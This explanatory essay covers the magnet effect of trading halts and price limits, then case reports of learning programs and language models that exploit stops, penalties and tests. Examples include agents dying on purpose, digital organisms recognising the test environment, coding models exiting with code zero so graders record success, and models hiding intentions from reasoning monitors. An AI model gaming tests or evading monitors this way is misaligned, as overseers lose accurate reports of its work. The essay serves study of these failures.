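Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether a price moves up or down by one tick, the smallest step allowed. Whenever the price climbs from far below to a chosen level, the move that first reaches the level is always upward. The move before it is also upward, because a price one tick below the level must have come from two ticks below, or it would have touched the level already. Across all such climbs, the third-last move averages half a tick upward and the fifth-last about 0.38 of a tick. The price seems to accelerate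 toward the level, even though every move is a coin toss, because the sample includes only climbs that reached the level.

A second difficulty in real markets is that the news moving a price to a threshold also makes trading heavy and volatile, whether or not a halt or price limit applies.

One remedy is to compare the real threshold with a placebo, a price level that triggers nothing. The coin-toss effect is just as strong at the placebo, so any extra acceleration at the real threshold needs another explanation. Researchers can also compare price moves that ended in a halt with large moves from before the exchange had a halt rule, or compare the same market before and after the exchange changes its limit. To avoid selecting by outcome, they can record the distance to the threshold at every moment, including times when the price turned back, and check whether volatility rises as the distance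 shrinks.

### Korean stocks under two price limits

Du, Liu and Rhee (2005) combine several of these remedies in *An Anatomy of the Magnet Effect*, which uses the orders and transactions in 385 stocks on the Korea Stock Exchange from September 1998 to March 1999. The exchange widened its daily price limit from 12 to 15 percent in December 1998. The sample contains 3,460 limit hits, 2,668 of them upward.

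Du and colleagues divided the half hour before each hit into ten three-minute intervals and compared each interval with the same stock's average on days without a hit. Under the 12 percent limit, trading volume before an upward hit was 0.8 standard deviations above normal in the first interval and 5.3 in the last. Investors also turned to market orders, which trade at once at the best price available, instead of naming a price and risking no trade. The volume of market buy orders rose from 0.4 to 3.3 standard deviations above normal.

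To measure acceleration, the researchers fitted the curve

*y* = α + β*i* + γ*i*²,

where *i* numbers the intervals from 1 to 10. Each change in *y* then exceeds the previous one by 2γ, so a positive γ means that the approach speeds up. They found positive values for both price and volume, but a coin-toss price would produce those too. The more useful figures come from a placebo. After December 1998, a stock could pass 12 percent on its way to 15 percent, and no rule applied at 12.

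| Upward move | Limit in force | γ for price | γ for trading volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 12%, a real limit | 12% | 0.062 | 0.102 |
| To 15%, a real limit | 15% | 0.038 | 0.076 |
| To 12%, a placebo | 15% | 0.021 | 0.041 |

Prices accelerated about three times as strongly at 12 percent when that was the actual limit as when it was not. But the two periods also differed in other ways. The Korean share index rose 66 percent in the first period and 20 percent in the second, and the exchange lengthened its morning session and ended Saturday trading on the same day the limit changed.

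The second and third rows come from the same months, so comparing them avoids that problem, and the real limit still shows nearly twice the acceleration of the placebo. Because the two rows use different price levels, Du and colleagues checked whether prices naturally accelerate more before moves of 15 percent than before moves of 12 percent. In a sample of 587 stocks on Nasdaq, which had no price limits at the time, prices accelerated before both levels, with no significant difference. A little over half of the acceleration before Korea's 15 percent limit is therefore about what a large move would show without a limit, and the limit probably accounts for much of the rest.

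### Pauses in single American stocks

American exchanges introduced five-minute pauses for single stocks after the Flash Crash. Hautsch and Horvath compared 195 of these pauses on Nasdaq with 1,755 large price moves from January 2009 to May 2010, before the rule existed. They matched each pause with about nine moves in the same stock and direction.

Volatility was significantly higher in the half hour before a pause than before the matched moves. The gap between the best buying and selling prices was already about 10 percent wider 45 minutes before the pause, and trading volume began to rise about 20 minutes before it. For half an hour after the pause, volatility was about twice as high as after the matched moves.

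Some of the difference may come from the matching, because larger moves bring more volatility with or without a rule. For nearly three of the sample's four years, a stock had to move 10 percent within five minutes to trigger a pause, while a matched move only had to exceed 5 percent.

Hautsch and Horvath also found that some traders began placing orders against the price movement before a pause. The volume of standing orders near the current price was about 25 percent larger than before the matched moves. Hautsch and Horvath suggest that traders are more willing to bet on a reversal when they know that a pause will protect them if the price keeps moving the same way. During the pause, investors could place and cancel orders but not trade. They canceled about 70 percent of the orders they placed then, compared with more than 80 percent in normal times, so most of these orders were probably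 not just tests of the market.

A pause rule could make trading more hectic in the half hour before a pause and still reduce how often prices reach the threshold. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) describes a study by Brogaard and Roshak of extreme price moves in the 2,000 largest American stocks before and after the rule took effect. The study's results are consistent with well-informed traders holding back near the threshold to avoid triggering a pause. According to Hautsch and Horvath, the same study found that pauses made extreme moves smaller but left prices underreacting. This is compatible with Hautsch and Horvath's own result, which covers only price moves that ended in a pause.

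### Tracking the distance to the trigger

The best-known evidence for a magnet effect comes from Taiwan, where a stock could move at most 7 percent a day. Cho and co-authors (2003) modeled five-minute price changes from 1998 and 1999. According to Du and colleagues, they found that prices clearly accelerated toward the upper limit, but the evidence for the lower limit was weak. Hsieh and co-authors (2009) found a magnet effect in Taiwanese transactions from 2000 using logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Sifat and Mohamad consider this method an improvement because it can show how near the limit the effect begins.

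Hui Chen and his co-authors built a model that predicts a magnet effect from investors paying off their debts. They tested it on trades from 2013 to 2020 in E-mini futures, which closely follow the S&P 500, and measured how far the market was from the nearest circuit-breaker threshold at each moment. Vereckey reports that as the market neared a threshold, volatility and trading volume rose and returns became more skewed toward large falls. Volatility also rose faster the closer the market came.

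The model predicts all of this, but distance to the threshold is almost equivalent to the size of the day's fall. An index that is down 5 percent is 2 percentage points from the Level 1 threshold, and one that is down 6 percent is 1 point away. Markets without breakers are also volatile during large falls. Comparing times of day could separate the effect of the breaker from the effect of the fall, because Levels 1 and 2 no longer apply from 3:25 p.m. An index that is down 6 percent at 3:20 is 1 point from a halt, but at 3:30 it would have to be down 20 percent before trading stopped. If traders respond to the breaker, they should behave differently at those two times.

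The index also rarely comes close to the threshold. The exchanges' own review, *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), counts only five days since single-stock price bands began in 2013 on which the index fell at least 6 percent, all between March 9 and March 18, 2020. The evidence on regular-hours trading within a percentage point of the threshold therefore comes from less than two weeks of one crisis.

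### The market-wide halts of 1997 and 2020

The table gives the MWCB Working Group's times and figures for the five days on which the US market-wide breaker has stopped trading.

| Date | First halt | Fall at the first halt | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 27, 1997 | 2:36 p.m. | 4.54% | Second halt at 3:30 p.m., closed 7.2% down |
| March 9, 2020 | 9:34:13 a.m. | 7% | Low of 8.01% |
| March 12, 2020 | 9:35:44 a.m. | 7% | Low of 9.58% |
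| March 16, 2020 | 9:30:01 a.m. | 7% | Low of 12.18% |
| March 18, 2020 | 12:56:17 p.m. | 7% | Low of 9.83% |

In 1997, trading resumed at 3:06 p.m. and the Dow lost another 200 points in 24 minutes. That triggered the second halt, which lasted for the rest of the day because it began in the last hour of trading. The MWCB Working Group recounts the view that traders sold after the first halt partly because the second threshold was near and reaching it would end trading for the day. In a study that Du and colleagues cite, Goldstein and Kavajecz found that sellers used more market orders in the nine minutes before the halt. Sifat and Mohamad add that many buyers canceled their standing orders. We would expect both behaviors if traders feared being locked in, but traders might do the same in any steep fall.

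The MWCB Working Group concluded that the 7 and 13 percent thresholds have no magnet effect. It took no view on the 20 percent threshold, which no fall has approached. Its main argument is that the index kept falling after each halt in March 2020 and settled at levels unrelated to either threshold. On March 11, moreover, the index fell 6.07 percent and reversed before reaching 7 percent.

The index fell further after the halts, which suggests that it would have crossed 7 percent at some point anyway. But traders could still have made it cross sooner through a magnet effect, and the further falls don't show whether they did. The index also came close to a threshold twice without reaching it, falling 6.07 percent on March 11 and 12.18 percent on March 16. This is evidence against a strong magnet effect, but not against a weak one.

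The three halts at the start of the day provide little evidence of how traders act as a halt approaches. On March 16, trading stopped one second after the opening, before most S&P 500 stocks had completed an opening auction. Before all three halts, stock-index futures had fallen to their own 5 percent limit overnight, so the selling had built up before the stock market opened.

March 18 is the exception because the index began to fall at about 10:45 a.m. and took more than two hours to reach the threshold, which gave traders time to anticipate the halt. In most groups of securities, the volume on offer at the best prices between 12:50 and 12:55 p.m. was similar to its level in January, before the crisis, so buyers had not withdrawn a few minutes before the halt. Trades and quotes from all four days also suggest that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts.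 This pattern fits avoidance or caution better than a rush to sell, but the evidence comes from only four events.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

China's market-wide circuit breaker took effect on January 4, 2016, with thresholds at 5 and 7 percent. The index crossed the first threshold early that afternoon, and trading paused for 15 minutes. Within minutes of reopening, the index reached the second threshold, which closed the market. On January 7 the same sequence was over less than half an hour after trading began. The authorities then abandoned the rule.

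In the Chinese halts, as in those of 1997, the second threshold was less than 3 percentage points beyond the first, and crossing it ended trading for the day, so anyone still holding shares when the market reopened had good reason to sell at once. In March 2020 the next American threshold was 6 points away and would have brought only another 15-minute halt, and the index did not reach it even on March 16. With so few cases, the difference could come from the news on those days, but the pattern is consistent with traders responding to how close the next halt is and how long it would last.

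In 2016 an advisory committee to the SEC cited evidence that selling in China had intensified as the market's decline approached 7 percent, and proposed raising the American Level 1 threshold to 10 percent. The committee member who later joined the MWCB Working Group no longer saw a need for the change after March 2020.

Researchers still disagree about how the breaker affected trading during those four days. According to Sifat and Mohamad's survey, Wong and co-authors find a magnet effect in 2016 data on Chinese share indexes and stocks, while Hao, who compared the change under the breaker with the change in a control group, finds none. Wang, Xu and Zhang report that the breaker did not reduce selling pressure or slow the fall, and that it worsened the imbalance between buyers and sellers of individual stocks. Jian and co-authors mostly found that trading in Chinese index futures cooled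 as the market neared the threshold, although sudden downward jumps became more likely.

### European interruptions with hidden thresholds

The largest sample of halts that provides evidence against a magnet effect comes from Europe. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) examined 3,271 volatility interruptions (short breaks in the trading of a single stock) on two major exchanges. Trading became less aggressive, less active and less volatile as the price approached the threshold. Before interruptions caused by falling prices, the price even began to recover.

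Some of these thresholds were public and others were secret. Trading slowed before both kinds, which suggests that knowing the threshold made little difference. Traders can't respond to a specific threshold they don't know, so the slowdown probably doesn't show them avoiding the trigger.

But selecting events that ended in an interruption should make prices seem to accelerate, as in the coin-toss example, and here they slowed down. The interruption rules may explain the slowdown. Sifat and Mohamad write that in a volatility interruption, the exchange stops trading when the next trade would take place outside the permitted range. Some exchanges reject the order that would have caused that trade. The final jump is then missing from the price record, and one large order can trigger an interruption after a quiet spell. In Korea, by contrast, the trade that hit the limit was recorded.

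### Why the studies disagree

Sifat and Mohamad list the market, data and method of 33 studies of the magnet effect. Sorting the list by these factors shows whether any of them explains why the studies disagree.

| Studies | Number | Found a magnet effect |
|---|---|---|
| All | 33 | 21 |
| Using prices within the day | 21 | 14 |
| Using daily prices only | 12 | 7 |
| Stocks and share indexes | 28 | 19 |
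| Other futures and commodities, and Nikkei futures | 5 | 2 |
| Mainland China | 9 | 4 |

Such counts treat weak and strong studies equally, and several of the studies share data or authors. Still, the simplest explanations do not fit the evidence.

The length of a halt does not seem to be the main factor in whether a magnet effect occurs. Researchers found the effect before the five-minute pauses on Nasdaq and in London, but Clapham found none before short interruptions elsewhere in Europe. Price limits in Korea, Taiwan and China can keep a trader from buying or selling until the next day, and results from those markets range from a clear effect to none.

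The kind of rule does not explain the split either, because most of the Chinese studies examine the same daily price limits and still reach opposite conclusions. In one study, Wan and co-authors even found a mild tendency for Shanghai stock prices to move away from the limit.

Some studies disagree because their methods differ. In Taiwan, Huang and co-authors found no effect in daily prices, whereas Cho's and Hsieh's groups found one in intraday prices. The intraday evidence deserves more weight because a closing price can't show what happened in the last half hour before a limit hit. Overall, though, the table shows only a small difference between results from the two kinds of data. Among studies with a comparison group, Du and co-authors found an effect, as did Hautsch and Horvath, but Hao did not.

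A better explanation may be whether a trader who is shut out of one market can trade in another. Berkman and Steenbeek found no magnet effect in futures on Japan's Nikkei index. According to Du and colleagues, they attributed this to the same futures trading in both Osaka and Singapore. A trader who expected to be shut out in Osaka could trade in Singapore instead, so she had little reason to hurry. Sifat and Mohamad likewise point out that futures usually have close substitutes. Only two of the five futures and commodity studies found an effect, though five studies are too few to settle the matter.

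In Taiwan, the pull toward price limits was stronger when prices rose than when they fell. In Korea, trading was heavier before upper limits than before lower ones, although prices accelerated more toward the lower limits. This is puzzling if people hurry because they fear being stuck with shares, since that fear should make the pull strongest when prices fall. Restrictions on short selling, or selling borrowed shares, may explain part of the difference, and the rest may be due to some buyers wanting the price to reach the upper limit.

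### Why closing at the upper limit pays

The clearest evidence that traders seek a trigger comes from the Shenzhen Stock Exchange, where most stocks had a daily price limit of 10 percent. In *Daily Price Limits and Destructive Market Behavior*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2017) used records of individual trading accounts from 2012 to 2015. Stocks subject to the 10 percent limit closed at their upper limit 21,005 times, or about one closing price in fifty.

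A speculator can profit by pushing a stock up to its price limit because the limit keeps other investors from seeing how much further the price would have risen. Suppose the limit is 10 percent and a piece of news is equally likely to justify a rise of 8, 10, 12 or 14 percent, but most investors cannot tell which. Without manipulation, the stock closes at the limit only when the news justifies a rise of at least 10 percent. Investors who see it close there therefore estimate that the news justifies a 12 percent rise on average, and they will pay that much the next morning. When the news justifies only 8 percent, a speculator can buy until the stock closes at the limit, then sell the next day at 12 percent above the original price. If the stock closed up 9 percent instead, other investors would see that the limit had not held it back and would have no reason to pay more.

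If the other investors allowed for such speculators, they would know that the stock might close at the limit after any of the four kinds of news, so they would pay only 11 percent. The speculator would still profit, but on average the stocks would be worth what people paid for them. If investors overlook the speculators, they pay 12 percent for stocks worth 11 percent on average. Prices later fall, which indicates that the buyers were misled.

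Prices followed this pattern. Compared with similar stocks, a stock that closed at its upper limit opened 2.44 percent higher the next morning. It was up 2.59 percent two days after the limit hit, but after 120 trading days it was 1.21 percent below the price at which it had hit the limit. A stock that closed between 9 and 10 percent up, just short of the limit, opened 0.51 percent lower the next morning.

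On average, a speculator who buys near the closing price gains about 2.4 percent if the stock closes at the limit and loses about 0.5 percent if it just misses. These averages suggest that, before trading costs, she profits if more than about one attempt in six succeeds. She would actually need to succeed somewhat more often, because the average gain includes stocks that reached the limit on strong news without any help from speculators.

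Ting Chen and colleagues mention two further advantages. News reports on stocks that hit the limit attract new buyers the next day. Everyone can also see a large rise during the day, so speculators who have never met can join in without agreeing on a plan. Korean records suggest that the opportunity also exists outside China. Du and colleagues found that the stock closed at the limit in two thirds of upper limit hits, and 78 percent of those stocks opened higher on the next day without a limit hit.

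### Who bought and who sold

Ting Chen's team sorted individual investors into five groups by the average value of their shares in the previous year and put institutions in a sixth. The largest individual investors, with more than 10 million yuan in shares, accounted for 14 percent of trading in ordinary stocks. On days when a stock closed at its upper limit, they bought a net 0.69 percent of its tradable shares, and the next day they sold a net 0.51 percent. About 84 percent of the accounts in this group followed this pattern. Investors with less than 5 million yuan did the opposite as a group, and institutions bought on both days.

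The large investors also bought on days when a stock rose 8 or 9 percent and sold the next day, but in much smaller amounts. Ting Chen and co-authors suggest that some of these were failed attempts to reach the limit.

The more these investors bought on the day of a limit hit, the worse the stock did afterwards. Their average purchase was associated with a return about 2.3 percentage points lower over the next 120 trading days. On ordinary days, the stocks they bought tended to do better than others. These investors were evidently good at choosing stocks in general, so they probably didn't keep buying at the limit by mistake.

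However, the records show only what each group bought and sold each day, without the times of the trades. An investor who buys when a stock is up 9 percent pushes the price toward the limit. One who buys after the stock reaches the limit only helps keep it there until the close, and one who buys expecting it to reach the limit anyway may have no effect. All three would buy on the first day and sell on the second, so the records can't distinguish them. Seasholes and Wu had earlier described skilled traders who buy stocks at the limit and sell them to investors attracted by the news, which doesn't require pushing the price to the limit.

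Ting Chen's team does not try to identify manipulators, but notes that the strategy appears in the news and in some enforcement cases. In a short summary of the study, *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2017) go further and say that large investors' buying produces the magnet effect. Such buying would explain why the pull in Taiwan was stronger toward the upper limit, though the daily records alone cannot prove it. There is also evidence of manipulation around trading thresholds outside China. Sifat and Mohamad cite work by McDonald and Michayluk on suspicious trading near a threshold in the French market.

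### When the limit fell from 10 to 5 percent

The researchers used a rule for companies in trouble to test whether the limit matters or whether large investors are simply exploiting people who buy any stock that has risen sharply. A company that reports losses for two years in a row receives "special treatment" status, and its daily limit shrinks from 10 to 5 percent. Investors can usually tell by the end of January that this will happen, but the limit changes only in March or April, so the change itself brings almost no news about the company.

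The sample covers 119 such stocks for 60 days before and after the change. Under the 10 percent limit, large investors bought 0.11 percent of the tradable shares on days when a stock rose more than 5 percent, and they bought a little more the next day. Under the 5 percent limit, they bought 0.15 percent on days when the stock hit the limit and sold 0.05 percent the next day. The switch from next-day buying to next-day selling is good evidence that the limit changed their behavior. However, the amounts are small, and they sold only a third of what they had just bought, compared with about three quarters for ordinary stocks.

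After a stock hit the 5 percent limit, the next morning's opening price rose 1.6 percentage points more than after a rise above 5 percent under the old limit. Some of this would happen without speculation, because a tighter limit leaves more of the response to real news for the next day. But a delayed response to news should not cause a later fall, and between the 11th and the 120th day, stocks lost about 17 percentage points more than they had after large rises under the old limit. The fall was steeper when large investors had bought more on the day the stock hit the limit.

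Ting Chen's team also found that rises of more than 4 percent became more frequent under the tighter limit and concluded that it might amplify extreme price moves. This finding is weaker evidence than the change in trading. News that justifies a 10 percent rise used to produce one day with a rise above 4 percent. Under a 5 percent limit, the same news produces two such days, with a rise of 5 percent on the first and 4.8 percent on the second.

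### The missing strategy at the lower limit

A similar profit seems possible when prices fall. Stocks that closed at the 10 percent lower limit opened another 1.13 percent down the next morning and recovered over the following months. A speculator could push a stock to its lower limit, let other investors infer that the news was even worse, and buy the shares back more cheaply the next day.

Large investors instead sold on the day of the hit and sold less the next day. Ting Chen and co-authors attribute the difference to the difficulty of short selling in China. The rules had allowed it for a list of stocks since 2010, but at the end of 2015 borrowed shares sold short came to less than 0.005 percent of tradable shares in Shenzhen. Almost no one could have tried the strategy without already owning the stock, and owners would have had to sell at a 10 percent loss on the day to gain about 1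 percent by the next morning.

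## Case reports of learning systems that exploited stops, resets and penalties

A speculator in Shenzhen must understand what other investors will infer from a price limit to profit from it, but a learning program can exploit a stop without such understanding, because training strengthens whatever behavior raised its reward.

Reward hacking occurs when a program earns high reward in a way its designers did not intend. Often the program exploits a flaw in the score or the simulated physics. Less often, it exploits something meant to control it, such as a stop, a reset, a penalty or a test.

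Case reports can show that a behavior is possible, and often why it occurs, but not how common it is. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked researchers who evolve programs to send in surprising stories. They received 90 and published 32, but runs in which nothing odd happened went unreported. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a post that introduced a master list of cases, likewise includes clear hacks but not solutions that are merely poor.

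### Seeking a stop or a reset

An agent that loses points at every step has a reason to end the episode early. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, isolates this effect. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. It should keep moving in the version where every step earns 1 point, and end the episode in the version where every step loses 1.

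The two tasks test imitation learning, in which an algorithm infers a reward function from demonstrations. Many implementations wrongly give every end state a value of zero. If the inferred rewards are negative everywhere else, the agent ends the episode as soon as it can, even if the demonstrator carried on. Such an algorithm does well on the second task and badly on the first, so a designer who ran only the second would miss the error. Estimating the value of the end state, instead of assuming it is zero, fixes the problem.

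*DeepMimic* (2018) trained simulated characters to imitate example movements. To discourage falling, it ended the episode when a character's torso touched the ground, so the character earned nothing for the remaining time. This works as long as a character on its feet earns positive reward.

A program can also use one stop to avoid another. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays Nintendo games without being given the rules. It uses a short recording of a person playing to find numbers in the console's memory that tend to rise, such as the score. It then simulates many sequences of button presses and chooses those that raise the numbers further.

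In Tetris, placing a piece earns a few points, so the program stacked pieces carelessly and never completed a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it that way. In Bubble Bobble, a game about trapping monsters in bubbles, it paused for about 1,000 frames (17 seconds), until its search found a sequence of moves that killed three monsters. Murphy thinks the pause probably counted as modest progress because some numbers in memory, such as the position in the music, kept rising.

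Murphy suggested letting the program skip a turn rather than simply forbidding the pause button. Skipping would give the search more time without a pause. In Tetris, where no good move was left, the program might then skip turns forever.

The same program wasted lives in Bubble Bobble because dying was a fast way to reach the corner where the character reappears. It became careful only on its last life, when another death would have ended the game.

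*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) describes an agent, trained with evolution strategies, that repeatedly killed itself in the Atari game Qbert. Training episodes continued after a death so that agents could learn strategies spanning several lives. This agent jumps off the platform when an enemy is next to it. The enemy follows and dies, which earns the agent enough points to regain the lost life, and the agent repeats this instead of finishing the level.

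The agent gains from killing the enemy and would jump just as readily if the jump did not lose it a life, so this is not quite seeking. The penalty is too small to deter it. Ending each training episode at the first death would break the cycle but also rule out the strategies that Chrabaszcz and colleagues wanted to allow.

An agent can even benefit from a stop that affects another agent. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 university contest in which programs played five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One evolved player opened with a move extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which the rules counted as a loss. A limit on the distance of a move would have prevented this exploit.

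### Dying on purpose under human supervision

In the Atari game Road Runner, the player earns points while running from a coyote. An agent can score more by dying at the right moment on Level 1 and repeating part of it than by moving on to Level 2, which takes a long time to learn. Deep reinforcement learning agents were already known to do this when Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to prevent it in *Trial without Error*.

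For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched every frame and replaced any catastrophic action with a safe one. The agent received a penalty for proposing the catastrophic action. The researchers then trained a classifier, the blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and used it to oversee the agent for another 12 to 24 hours. They chose catastrophes that a last-moment correction can prevent: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on Level 1 of Road Runner.

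Agents without supervision caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, while supervised agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. The Pong blocker even stopped every attempt to enter the forbidden zone by an agent that had previously earned reward for entering it.

Road Runner was harder. Unsupervised agents died on Level 1 about once in 200 frames. The supervised agent learned to defeat an early version of the blocker and died, on average, about once in 500 frames. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the blocker's training labels and retrained it, which reduced the rate to one death in 10,000 frames.

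The blocker did not remove the agent's incentive to die, because the agent could still score more points by repeating Level 1 than by playing Level 2. Any death that the blocker failed to recognize therefore let the agent score more. Counting the points from each part of Level 1 only once would have removed the incentive.

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received penalties but had no blocker after the person stopped supervising. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than any reward an agent could get in an episode, so causing a catastrophe could never increase its total reward. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than unsupervised ones, but the rate did not fall to zero. To find out why, the researchers counted how often a Pong agent under the blocker still attempted a catastrophe.

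| How the agent chose actions | Still learning? | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly, using its policy's probabilities | Yes | 0.012 |
| Always the most probable action | Yes | 0.079 |
| Randomly, using its policy's probabilities | No | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | No | 0 |

The rate fell only when the researchers stopped the agent from learning. An agent that avoids catastrophes receives no more penalties, and further training gradually erases what it learned from the earlier ones. It has to try a catastrophic action again to relearn that such actions are bad. The probability of a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30 percent in the agent that was still learning. A trigger can therefore keep firing even though the agent is penalized for it, and someone reading only the log could mistake this forgetting for an attempt to set off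 the trigger.

An agent that avoids its trigger also makes it harder to train a blocker, because examples of catastrophes become rare. Early in training, about one Pong observation in 166 involved a catastrophe. At 0.8 seconds per observation, the person needed about four hours to label 120 catastrophes. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, catastrophes occurred only about once in 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples would take 110 days.

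### Avoiding a stop at the expense of the task

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) fine-tunes policies so that an expert has to use an emergency stop less often. The stop ends the training episode. When the algorithm treated that end as final, with no further reward to come, the policy learned to put avoiding interventions above everything else, and its success rate collapsed. This happened even when the researchers set the added fine-tuning reward to zero.

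In the earlier example, every step earns 1 point and continuing is worth 10 at a discount factor of 0.9. If the algorithm treats the stop as a true end, an action that leads to it is worth only 1, compared with 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 without the stop. The stop therefore carries a penalty of 9 points that the designer never wrote into the reward. The paper's remedy is to record the stop as a truncation. The episode still ends, but the algorithm adds the discounted estimated value of the next state, so the action is worth 10 again.

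An agent may also exploit a trigger by staying just below its threshold. Pinball machines stop play when a sensor detects a tilt. This is meant to prevent players from controlling the ball by moving the table. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the master list, quotes a 2019 report by Lapuschkin and co-authors on an agent that nudged a simulated table so that the ball kept passing back and forth over a high-scoring switch "without causing a tilt". A more sensitive sensor would catch these nudges, but it might also penalize ordinary play.

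### Gaming a sensor or a test

According to Lehman and colleagues, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate, cope with harmful mutations. To stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, he paused the system at every mutation, measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

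Copying rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received them. This required no planning by the organisms, because the test deleted mutants that copied quickly in it, and the fast mutants that survived were those that stopped copying there.

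Ofria's first fix was to draw the test inputs from the same random distribution as in the normal environment. The organisms could no longer recognize the test, but they evolved to sometimes perform the tasks that sped up copying and sometimes skip them. A mutant that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could copy itself faster afterwards. His second fix, which worked, was to track copying rates in the normal environment and delete any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. This measured the behavior he wanted to prevent directly, so organisms could no longer pass by luck.

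A sensor can also miss events because of where it is placed. *Specification Gaming Examples* quotes a hobbyist who connected a neural network to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, and rewarded it for speed and penalized it for hitting its bumper sensors. The robot learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers at the back. The penalty was meant to prevent collisions but applied only to those at the front, so a rear bumper would be the obvious fix. The only source is the hobbyist's tweet, which gives no data on how often the robot hit things before or after training.

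Lehman and colleagues also describe software that Robert Feldt evolved to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Solutions scored well if they put little stress on the aircraft and pilot. Some applied a force so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and came out as zero, so the most dangerous braking escaped the penalty and earned a perfect score. A check that rejects numbers outside the valid range would remove this loophole.

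GenProg is a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs. To stop programs from running indefinitely, researchers limited their processor time. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which used no processor time but never finished. In a different experiment, candidates scored well if their output matched correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring function then gave perfect marks to it and all the others. The researchers eventually obtained working repairs by changing the scoring or forbidding such behavior.

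### Coding models that exit before a test can fail

Developers now train language models on coding tasks with a similar kind of score. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual method. Developers give the model a public code repository from before someone fixed a particular fault, along with a description of the fault. They then run hidden tests that fail on the old code and should pass on a correct repair. The reward depends on these tests, which only approximately measure whether a repair is correct.

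The paper lists exiting early with a success status as one of the known hacks. When a program ends, it returns a number to the software that started it. Zero means it ended without an error, and a failed test normally produces a different number. If the model's code ends the whole process with a zero before any test has failed, the grader records a success.

In an example from *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the task is to write a function that checks whether one list contains another. Three assertions test the function, and each raises an error if the function gives the wrong answer. The hacked function contains only a command to exit the program with code zero. When the first assertion calls the function, the program ends before the assertion can check the answer.

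The model thus ends the program before it can stop with an error that would mark the model's code as wrong. Hiding the tests does not prevent this, because the trick works no matter what they check. A grader could require evidence that every test ran, such as a count kept by a separate process that the model's code cannot access.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions to test whether models recognize the early exit as a hack. In one question, models judge whether exiting early would comply with an instruction not to hack. A model that mistook the exit for compliance could break the instruction without recognizing that it had done so, and a stricter instruction alone would not help.

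Researchers have measured how often models hack their rewards in general, but not how often they do so by exiting early. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports tests of OpenAI's o3 by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. On one task in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, o3 eventually hacked its reward in every run. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST, another set of tasks. METR suggests that this may be because o3 could see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench, but notes that the RE-Bench tasks may also be harder and that the supporting software differed. A rate measured on one set of tasks may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate on another.

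The default prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* tells the model that some training environments can be exploited by exiting early or memorizing test answers, so hacking rates under that prompt cannot show how often a model would discover these exploits by itself. *Your AIs don't do what you want*, a 2026 forum post, collects more than 3,000 examples of reward hacking in actual use, some of which cost thousands of dollars. These examples cannot give a hacking rate either, because nobody knows how many tasks the models completed without hacking.

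Training against reward hacking can hide it from a monitor without ending it. In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to read a stronger model's written reasoning during training and flag reward hacking. This can work far better than monitoring only the model's actions and outputs. But OpenAI warns that models trained with strong supervision directly on their reasoning can learn to hide their intentions and continue to misbehave. The monitor is triggered by the intentions a model writes down, so a model that stops writing them down but keeps hacking is gaming the trigger.

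Learning to hack can also make a model behave badly in other situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Anthropic reported it in models that had learned to hack during production training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) followed up with other training environments and found some of the same effect. *Shallow Beliefs* found that fine-tuning models on synthetic documents did not protect them against emergent misalignment.

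## Language-model agents facing shutdown and blocked actions

Unlike the programs in these case reports, a language model can read a stop instruction it has never seen before and relate it to its task. Researchers therefore test trained models by giving them a task and then telling them to stop.

### Instructions, blocks and weaker models

The simplest fallback for a language-model agent is a message telling it to shut down, which the agent must carry out itself. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, points out that such an instruction is just one more consideration for the model to weigh. But a model's output has no effect until the program running the model executes it. To send an email, for example, the model writes a request, and the program with access to the account sends the email. The program can therefore halt the agent whatever the model writes.

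A classifier can act at this point, before the program executes anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Routing passes a request to a weaker model instead of blocking it. Anthropic adopted this fallback when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using one model's answers to train another). Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, answers the flagged requests, and the user receives a notice. Fewer than 5 percent of sessions triggered the fallback. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously and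 concedes that they also catch harmless requests.

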